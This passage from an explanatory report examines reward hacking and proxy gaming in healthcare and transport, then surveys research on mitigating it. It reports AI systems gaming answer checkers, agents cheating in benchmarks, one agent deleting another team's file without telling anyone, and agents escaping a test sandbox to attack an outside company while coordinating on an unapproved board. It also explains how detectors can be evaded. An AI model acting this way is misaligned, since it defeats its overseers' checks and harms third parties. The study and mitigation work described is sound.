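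Official inquiries have mostly found fault with people rather than software. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the government demanded benefits back. The software worked as officials had designed it, but it relied on a bad proxy, like the American program that used cost as a proxy for illness. In transport, the driverless taxi company Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal regulators a false report, written by its staff, about a crash in San Francisco. The report left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian along the road.

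### AI note-taking and higher bills

Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a doctor and patient talking and draft the clinical note. Related software scans the patient's record, including the note and test results, for diagnoses that the hospital can bill. American insurers commonly pay a hospital a fixed sum for each admission, based on the patient's diagnosis group. The sum is higher if the record lists complications, so one extra diagnosis can raise the bill without any change in treatment.

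In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers' hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025. They focused on anaemia caused by bleeding after childbirth because it is often treated with a blood transfusion, which also appears in the claims. The table compares hospitals where this diagnosis became at least 30% more common with the others. The rows on transfusions per 100 diagnoses are calculated from their figures.

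| Maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals: anaemia recorded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusions per 100 diagnoses | 20 | 10 |
| Other hospitals: anaemia recorded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 diagnoses | 14 | 13 |

The fast-growing hospitals at first recorded anaemia at about half the rate of the others, so they may have been missing real cases. That could explain roughly the first four percentage points of the increase. By 2025, however, they recorded anaemia one and a half times as often as the other hospitals and gave transfusions at nearly the same rate. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that the analysis relies on the assumption that patients with this diagnosis should receive transfusions. Doctors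 often treat milder anaemia with iron, so the lack of a transfusion does not prove that the diagnosis was false.

An insurer's audit provides stronger evidence. It covered maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of admissions with this diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, valid diagnoses made up at most 4.7% of admissions, and most of the increase was unjustified. But the insurer stood to gain from that result, and the hospital system was one of the most extreme in the country.

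It is less certain that AI caused the increase, because the claims don't show which hospitals used it. Wennberg and colleagues inferred its influence from the timing, the concentration of growth in a few hospitals and the particular diagnoses involved. They also cite research showing that hospitals were already billing for more severe illness between 2012 and 2019, before they had generative AI.

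Estimates of the cost have the same weakness. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...* puts the possible national cost of more aggressive coding with AI at about $2.3 billion, most of it for outpatient care. Niasse's *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026) reports a later study by the association, which estimated that AI tools had cost its own insurers nearly $1 billion over two years. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...* (2026). Some of these diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, and software that reads every test result is much less likely to miss it than a busy person is.

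The American Hospital Association calls the accusation unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and a specialist quoted by HFMA, an association for health care finance staff, says that capturing diagnoses more accurately is often just better documentation. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky similarly argue in *Policy brief* (2025) that busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions, so a longer list of diagnoses may be more accurate.

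Researchers who knew which doctors had the software found a small effect. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who adopted AI scribes with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 0.04 more "relative value units" per visit, or about $1.30 at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week. The overall gain was $3,044 a year per doctor, whereas one vendor cited by Wennberg and colleagues advertises $13,000. Insurers did not reject the adopters' claims more often, but Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the extra billing reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The study covered only outpatient visits, so it does not contradict the findings on maternity wards.

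If part of the increase is gaming, the hospitals that buy the software are doing it, with encouragement from vendors, because software that searches for billable diagnoses is doing what its buyers want. In discussions reported in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, clinicians often valued scribes for supporting billing codes and capturing the wording that payment rules require. A scribe would be reward hacking if its vendor rewarded it for approved payments, hoping that it would document real illnesses more fully, and it learned to invent illnesses. No published evidence shows this.

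Insurers have responded with software of their own. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026) describes both healthcare providers and insurers using AI to handle requests for advance approval of treatment. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically paying many claims for complex visits at the next lower rate unless the records clearly justified the higher one. Dai and colleagues warn that insurers may also cut their basic rates to offset the extra billing. A clinic without an AI scribe would then earn less for the same work, which would push it to buy one. English hospitals faced similar pressure when they had to record more palliative care to keep up with their neighbours.

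### Predicting when care should end

Insurers can also use predictions to limit what they pay for. nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, uses records of similar patients to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had relied on the program to end payment for care that the patients' doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth replied that the program does not make coverage decisions and only helps to plan care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, leaving those for breach of contract and breach of good faith, but did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

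The 90% error rate alleged in the lawsuit is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, so the share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall rate is probably below 90%.

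According to the health news site STAT, managers told naviHealth staff in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length predicted by a computer program. A target like this can make the predictions look accurate even when they are wrong. Suppose the program predicts 17 days for a patient who needs 25. If the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home, the record will show a 17-day stay, exactly as predicted. A later version of the program trained on such records would learn to predict 17 days for similar patients.

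In October 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 22.7% of requests for this kind of care in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but how much the software contributed to it is unknown. If the families are right, the insurer gamed its duty to pay for necessary care, and the program only supplied a number. The case would then resemble that of the invented hospital, whose managers bought software to predict survival and then refused everyone below a cut-off.

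### Medical language models that exploited an answer checker

Language models have hacked their rewards during training on medical questions. In a 2025 project called Med-RLVR, Microsoft researchers trained a small model on multiple-choice questions like those in US medical licensing exams. A simple program set the reward by checking that the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required places and had chosen the right letter, but it could not judge the reasoning. At one stage of training, the model began writing the answer straight into the space meant for reasoning.

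*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, another 2025 paper on medical questions, describes two such behaviours. Models gave an answer with no reasoning before it, or they used unusual formats for their reasoning that exploited the checker. A model that picks the right option from its wording gets the same reward as one that works out the diagnosis, and with four options even a random guess gets the reward a quarter of the time.

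In these experiments, the system itself gamed its measure. The gaming harmed no patients, and the chosen letter could still be correct. It could be more serious in a clinic, because doctors need to read the reasons for a recommendation to judge whether it fits their patient.

### How often general AI agents cheat

Much better figures exist for general AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its tests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its score for reward hacking is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the 20 models:

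| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes tests of AI agents in scenarios across 11 software environments. Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this.

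Small differences in the table mean little. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table, however, is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

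*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden code without going outside set limits. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the wrong system. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. When researchers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that the institute had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

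Whether an agent cheats also depends on its surroundings. In experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, 2026). When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Bevan and Hood's worry about honest staff whose neighbours game their measures seems to apply to these agents too.

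Cheating also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions, which found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases. In the most serious confirmed incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

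### Would agents cheat in hospitals and transport?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. Research by Anthropic gives this view some support, since models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But the percentages from Gray Swan's tests can't simply be applied to a hospital, because test designers look for situations that offer a shortcut, and much ordinary work may not offer one.

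Agents in these tests also have more freedom than most equipment in hospitals and transport. They can run programs and open or delete files, whereas a traffic-light controller can only change the lights. Restricting this freedom helps. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), simple measures to secure the test environment reduced cheating by 87.7%, from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks as before.

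A coding agent can find out within seconds whether its program passes a test, but a hospital has to wait a year for a one-year survival rate. A system that learned only from that rate would take a very long time to discover a loophole, and its supervisors would take just as long to notice the harm. However, general agents are already trained before they are deployed, so they can carry over habits from coding tasks. Some administrative measures also give quick feedback, such as whether an appointment falls within 14 days.

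Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A hypothetical agent told to book every new patient within 14 days, at a clinic with too few doctors, would be in the same position as the schedulers in Phoenix. It could meet the target with a small change to a record, by entering a false "desired date". Gaming by an AI system therefore seems more likely in scheduling, billing and reporting, where agents can edit the records others use to judge them, than in traffic lights or infusion pumps.

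### Flawed metrics or conflicting interests?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that recent incidents result from the way companies train their models, and do not show that AI has become too advanced to control. He says models learn to cheat and flatter because developers use reinforcement learning to raise imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Companies also adjust the whole model for each new kind of task, instead of building separate applications for coding or legal work. Acemoglu suspects that this distorts the model's behaviour in unrelated areas, but admits that nobody can be sure because the models are too complex. He proposes confining models to clearly defined tasks and training them on simpler measures that are harder to game.

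The British tests fit the first part of this argument, because the rate of cheating did not rise with capability and seemed to depend on how developers had trained each model. The remedy is less convincing for hospitals and transport. The agent that blocked the slip road had a narrow task and one simple measure, average speed, but it still found a loophole. One-year survival and the four-hour wait are simple measures too. A narrow system can still game its measure using whatever it controls, although it can do less damage, since a traffic controller cannot attack another company's computers.

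Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, argues in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026) that rogue machines are a smaller problem in medicine than the long-standing differences between what patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers want. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when the person who makes a decision does not fully share the goals of the person it is for. Doctors used to decide on patients' behalf, and AI will increasingly take over that role. Wachter considers the contest over billing minor, because decisions about tests, drugs and admissions drive most of America's $6 trillion in annual health spending.

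One of Wachter's examples is a 45-year-old man who has had back pain for a week and has no worrying symptoms. Guidelines advise against an MRI scan at this stage, but software might still recommend one if its owner had set it up to protect the hospital from lawsuits or earn money from scans. Another example is an imaginary Alzheimer's drug that costs $250,000 a year and delays decline by a few months. Software will always recommend it if it considers only the individual patient, but may not if it weighs the cost. Wachter says this is a choice about values that no technical improvement can settle.

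The medical evidence so far supports Wachter's view more than it supports fears of rogue systems. In the disputes over billing and nursing care, hospitals and insurers chose what the software was for. *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that similarly found that the AI tools that spread fastest were those that suited existing payment rules. But an institution's choice of goal and an AI system's own gaming can also combine. If a hospital rewards an agent for revenue, the conflict with patients and insurers comes from the hospital, and the agent may find ways to raise revenue that no manager would have approved. Investigators would then find it hard to say who had done the gaming, especially if managers had preferred not to ask about the agent's methods.

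## Can training make a flawed reward safer to optimise?

A hospital or city with no better measure can still change how an AI system learns from the measure it has. Researchers have tried to keep the system close to ordinary behaviour, to correct the reward as they find its flaws, and to discount rewards that look unreliable. Others try to detect bad policies after training. All of these methods need information that the reward itself does not contain, such as examples of acceptable driving or people's judgements about which outcome is better.

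### Why no simplified reward is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy "hackable" if an agent could raise the proxy and lower the true reward by switching from one policy to another. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable, so a change of policy that improves the agent's proxy score never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the robot never earns more for a set of rooms that the owner values less. Equal rewards for all three rooms can also fail. If the owner values the attic at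 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3, a clean kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, but the robot earns more by cleaning those two.

Even the safe proxy in this example becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. Suppose the proxy leaves out the kitchen, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans the attic 60% of the time and nothing else | 0.6 | 0.6 |
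| Cleans the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A robot that switches from the policy in the second row to the one in the first gains 0.1 on the proxy and loses 0.9 on the true objective.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, only two sorts of proxy are unhackable. One ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, which makes it essentially a rescaled version of that reward. The other gives every policy the same score, so an agent can learn nothing from it. This is because a policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, the agent can slightly change how often it takes certain actions so that the proxy total rises and the true total falls.

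It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, but designers would need to know a lot about the true reward to find it.

This definition is stricter than practice requires. One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however unlikely an agent is to find it. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and extremely well on the true objective. As Skalse and colleagues point out, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so its reward can safely ignore that possibility. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. But if no simplified reward is safe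 against every policy, designers have to limit which policies the agent can reach, or how hard it optimises.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues limit the policies. They count it as reward hacking when an agent trained on a correlated proxy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as ordinary human driving, and they prove a lower bound on how the true reward changes when a new policy replaces the baseline:

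Δ*T* ÷ *σ*<sub>T</sub> ≥ (1 ÷ *r*) · [Δ*P* ÷ *σ*<sub>P</sub> − √((1 − *r*²) · *D*)]

Δ*T* and Δ*P* are the changes in the average true reward and the average proxy reward. As in their definition, *r* is the correlation between the two rewards under the baseline, and each *σ* is a standard deviation. *D* measures how differently the two policies behave. It compares their occupancy measures, which record how often each combination of situation and action occurs, usually with less weight on later moments. The formula, known as the chi-squared divergence, is

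*D* = average of (frequency under the new policy ÷ frequency under the baseline) − 1

where the average covers everything that happens under the new policy.

For example, suppose cars are stationary 1% of the time in ordinary driving. If a new policy raises this to 11% and leaves the relative proportions of everything else unchanged, *D* is about 1. If it raises it to 21%, *D* is about 4. Increases in rarer behaviour raise *D* much more. If cars were ordinarily stationary only 0.1% of the time, an increase to 11% would make *D* about 12. If they were never stationary in ordinary driving, the bound would not apply.

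Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If *D* is 1, the right-hand side is (1 ÷ 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If *D* is 4, it is (1 ÷ 0.8) × (1 − 1.2) = −0.25, so the true reward may still rise, but the bound no longer rules out a fall. The bound stops guaranteeing a rise when *D* reaches about 2.8.

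The table gives the bound for the same proxy gain and other correlations.

| Correlation | Minimum change in true reward if *D* = 1 | Minimum change if *D* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.72 | +0.40 |
| 0.8 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.27 | −1.46 |

A strong correlation therefore lets an agent move further from ordinary behaviour, but only up to a limit. Blocking the slip road is so rare in ordinary driving that doing it makes *D* very large, and even a very strong correlation then offers no protection.

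To use this result in training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward. The penalty is proportional to √*D*, and the theory suggests multiplying √*D* by *σ*<sub>P</sub> · √(1 − *r*²), so a better proxy needs a lighter penalty. *D* is too hard to calculate exactly in a large simulator, so a second neural network learns to distinguish situations and actions under the new policy from those under the baseline. The agent loses points for those that this network identifies as typical of the new policy. The two networks train in turn.

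Chatbot developers commonly use a penalty on actions instead. It compares how likely each policy is to take an action in a given situation, but ignores how often the situation arises. It therefore stays small even when slightly reduced insulin doses add up to dangerous blood sugar levels. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, when actions affect later situations, almost no penalty of this kind can guarantee a minimum change in true reward. The usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also grows slowly. If something becomes 100 times as common as under the baseline, KL divergence weights it by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, while the chi-squared formula weights it by about 100.

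### How well the penalty worked

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators. Higher figures, meaning those closer to zero, are better.

| True reward (median of five training runs) | Traffic (thousands) | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
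| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True objective | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In traffic and insulin control, the occupancy penalty made a disastrous reward useful, closing about 85% of the gap between the baseline and an agent trained on the true objective. The action penalty did nearly as well in traffic but brought no real improvement in the other two simulators.

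The gains were much smaller in the epidemic simulator, where the occupancy penalty closed only 11% of the gap. The best version, which used the KL formula and compared situations but not actions, reached −10.24 and closed 21%. The baseline imitated strategies that governments had used against COVID-19. An agent trained on the true objective did far better than the baseline, presumably by behaving very differently, and a penalty for leaving the baseline also discourages such improvements.

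These results also somewhat overstate what a city could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties of many sizes and reported the one that led to the highest true reward. A city that could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. Calculating *r* also requires the true reward, though a city might estimate *r* from a small sample of carefully assessed journeys. Occupancy penalties did seem to work over a wider range of sizes than penalties on actions. Training could still fail by chance. In the traffic simulator, the version that did best in the epidemic simulator had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6 across the five runs, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

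The method also depends on a decent baseline. Suppose a hospital trains software to decide on admissions and uses its surgeons' past decisions as the baseline. If the surgeons already turned away the sickest patients to protect the survival rate, the software can keep turning them away without penalty. The method can stop an agent from making existing practice much worse, but it cannot detect gaming already present in that practice.

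### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed Preference-Based Reward Repair for cases where the baseline is too poor to stay close to. They call the baseline a reference policy and use it only for comparison, while they change the reward itself. The method has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the designers' proxy reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy in a simulator.
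3. Ask people to judge, for many pairs of runs, which of the two is better.
4. Train a neural network to add a correction to the proxy, so that the corrected reward fits these judgements.
5. Train a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeat from step 2.

The fourth step assumes that people usually but not always choose the run with the higher total reward. If the first run totals *A* and the second totals *B*, the probability of choosing the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>*B* − *A*</sup>). People would choose a run that is 2 points better 88% of the time.

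Many different corrections can fit the same judgements. If a person prefers a run that has the lower proxy score, the network could raise the reward for that run or lower it for the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added two terms to the training objective so that the network tends to lower the reward for the worse run, and leaves the proxy alone where it already agrees with the judgement. An invented example from the slip road illustrates why:

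| What the controller does | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the slip road | 10 | 1 |
| Makes room early for merging cars | 8 | 9 |
| Merges late (the reference policy) | 5 | 5 |

The agent first learns to block the slip road. A judge prefers merging late to blocking, so the network cuts the reward for blocking to, say, 4. After this single comparison, the agent learns to make room early, which is the best of the three options. If the network had instead raised the reward for merging late to 11, the agent would have copied the reference policy. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two extra terms, the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's behaviour, and the results became worse and less stable.

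The method can also miss the best option. Suppose the same example had a fourth option with a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of 10. Once the agent makes room early, judges prefer its runs to the reference policy's, and the proxy already ranks them the same way. The method therefore makes no further correction, and the agent never tries the fourth option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case, in which their method beats the reference policy but doesn't find the best solution.

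Starting from a flawed proxy is meant to require fewer comparisons than learning a reward from nothing. In one idealised problem, the method finds the best of *n* options after one comparison, while comparing random pairs takes *n* ÷ 2 on average, or 50 for 100 options. The researchers built this problem to suit their method, so the simulators are a better test.

| Simulator | Comparisons per round | After two rounds | One minute per comparison, two rounds |
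|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 361 | Level with learning a reward from nothing | 12 hours |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Better than every alternative | 51 hours |
| Epidemic | 6,241 | Better than every alternative | 208 hours |

With more rounds, reward repair matched or beat every alternative in all three simulators. The alternatives included the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, which worked less well with the weaker reference policies in the traffic and insulin tests. Reward repair still matched or beat them all when the reference policy was random, so it depends less on a decent starting policy than the occupancy penalty does.

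The last column of the table is hypothetical, because a program, not a person, made the comparisons, using the true reward and adding some random errors. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that collecting so many judgements from experts would cost too much. The judgements would also be hard to make. A full run in the insulin simulator lasts 20 days, which the researchers divided into thirds, so a doctor would have to compare two records of almost a week each. The researchers also cite work suggesting that people judge short stretches of behaviour by how far the decisions fell short of the best available ones, rather than by total reward. A doctor might therefore prefer a sensible dose that turned out badly to a reckless one that happened to work.

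People's judgements may also reflect their own interests, so the result of reward repair depends on who is chosen to judge. If a hospital's managers earn bonuses for its survival rate, they may prefer runs in which the software refuses the sickest patients, and the method would then change the reward to favour such refusals.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free judgements, and enough of them to cover every run that either policy could produce. Even a repaired reward is still a proxy, and when the researchers kept training an agent on the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, the agent's true performance eventually got worse.

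### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to trust a reward less when there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses two such signs. The agent trains several separate estimates of each action's value, which tend to disagree about situations it has seldom met. Several annotators also rate the action, and they may disagree about whether it is good. The agent then chooses the action with the highest score on

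*J* = *μ* ÷ [1 + *λ* · (*α* · *σ*<sub>m</sub> + *β* · *σ*<sub>h</sub>)]

where *μ* is the average estimated value, *σ*<sub>m</sub> is the spread of the estimates, and *σ*<sub>h</sub> is the spread of the annotators' ratings. The designer sets the overall strength of the discount, *λ*, and the weights *α* and *β*. Here is an invented example with *λ* = 2 and both weights at 0.5:

| Action | Average value | Spread of estimates | Spread of ratings | Score |
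|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a trap that pays well but does harm | 8 | 1 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Head for the real goal | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

An ordinary agent would enter the trap, but the discount makes the real goal more attractive.

Singha tested the method in small grids with such traps. In a ten-by-ten grid, a standard agent visited the traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, while the agent with the discount visited them 274 times, 93.6% fewer. In a six-by-six grid, visits fell from about 16 to nearly zero. Measuring the disagreement without discounting rewards reduced visits only to between 13 and 15. The agent's average true return in the smaller grid rose from −19.8 to −4.0 but stayed below zero, so it avoided harm better than it achieved its goal.

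The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where the estimates or annotators disagree. Singha's experiment made this true by design, because the three annotators were programs and one of them gave erratic ratings specifically in the trap states. If all three had consistently overrated the traps, their disagreement would have been zero, and the agent's own estimates would have converged as it gained experience. In the example above, the trap would then score 8 and the goal 3.

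Many proxies in medicine and transport are the wrong measure even though their values are certain. Everyone can agree on the average speed of 21 cars, including one stuck on the slip road. A hospital can calculate its survival rate just as precisely after turning away its sickest patients. Annotators would help only if they rated what happened to the drivers and patients, rather than confirming the figures.

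The formula can also favour worse actions when values are negative. An action with an average value of −10 and the same uncertainty as the trap scores −2, while an action with a value of −4 and no uncertainty scores −4, so the agent would choose the first, which is both worse and less certain. Singha shows only that the discount lowers the score of actions with positive values. The rewards in the traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators are mostly penalties, so designers would have to add a constant to make them positive, and the size of that constant could change which action scores highest.

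Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots. In one test, standard agents earned returns of about 350, while the agent with the discount stayed near 110. Singha counts this as a success because a robot trained separately with a penalty for jerky movement earned about 108, which suggests that the standard agents earned their higher returns by exploiting the simulated physics. That is plausible, but the return would also fall if the discount only made the agent less capable.

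### Detecting bad policies

If training cannot prevent reward hacking, a detector might catch it before anyone uses the policy. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 on policies from their traffic and epidemic simulators. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually from a fairly small model, that people had found acceptable. The detector calculated how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the situations an unknown policy got into, and a large difference suggested that the unknown policy was hacking its reward.

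Each detector was judged by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The detectors measured the distance between sets of probabilities using two standard formulas, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, and took either the average or the range of that distance over a run.

| Flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
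|---|---|---|---|
| Slip road: wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Slip road: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Slip road: average speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Narrowing lanes: wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic: no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors that used an average did little better than guessing when the proxy was average speed, although a person watching the simulation would notice a car that never merges. A few strange decisions can be lost in an average of many ordinary ones, which may be why using the range worked better on that task and on the epidemic task. But nobody could know in advance which detector would suit a new problem.

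The percentages are also imprecise because the tests used few policies. The first row is based on seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones. That makes 21 possible pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the result by almost five percentage points.

Distance from a trusted policy is an imperfect sign of harm, because a policy that is much better than the trusted one will also act differently. The early restrictions in the epidemic simulator may be an example. Designers could penalise whatever a detector flags during training, but training would then favour behaviour that the detector misses. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors used this way must be able to withstand such optimisation.

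*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better results from combining six detectors. The study used games, simulated robots and small grids, and three experts labelled 2,156 episodes. The combined system's precision was 78.4%, so about 22 of every 100 warnings were false alarms. Its recall was 81.7%, so it missed about 18 of every 100 cases of hacking. If hacking were rarer in practice than in the labelled episodes, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

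Some of these detectors work only if the true reward is known. One checks whether the ratio of proxy to true reward has changed, and another checks whether the correlation between the two has fallen. Both checks are possible in a simulator, where researchers have written the formulas for both rewards. A hospital could do something similar only afterwards and for a sample of patients, for example by following up those it had refused.

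### Keeping the reward out of the agent's reach

The methods so far work best against an agent that exploits a flawed measure. An agent that can tamper with the measure poses a further problem, because its reward may no longer depend on what happens in the world.

Suppose an agent controls an insulin pump and can also recalibrate the blood sugar sensor, and its reward is highest when the sensor reads between 4 and 10 mmol per litre. If the patient's real level is 14, the agent can give the right dose and wait, or it can lower the calibration by 8 so that the sensor reads 6 at once. Training reinforces whatever earned the reward, so a single accidental recalibration could lead the agent to do it routinely. If the reward instead came from a second sensor that the agent could not adjust, recalibrating the first would earn nothing, so training would not reinforce it.

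Separating the reward from the agent removes the incentive to tamper instead of relying on a penalty to outweigh it. In software, the agent must be unable to change the program that calculates the reward, the memory that stores it or the records used to calculate it. A scheduling agent rewarded for short waits should not be able to edit the dates used to calculate the wait, as the schedulers in Phoenix could.

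Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They point out that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering, provided that its inputs show the tampering's effects. For example, a pump's reward could include a large penalty for recalibration, but only if something other than the agent recorded each recalibration.

An occupancy penalty can help too. Laidlaw and colleagues tested one on a simulated robot that was supposed to water tomatoes. The robot earned points for tomatoes that appeared to be watered, and standing in a sprinkler made them all appear watered.

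| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Baseline policy | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 2.35 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | 9.17 |

The penalty discourages tampering that is rare under the baseline, but only if the second network can detect it. If an agent altered a file that was not part of the recorded situation, the network could not distinguish runs with tampering from runs without it, and the agent would receive no penalty. Reward repair has a similar weakness. Judges who see only the sensor's readings would prefer the run with the false calibration, much as the judges of the simulated robot hand mistook hovering for grasping.

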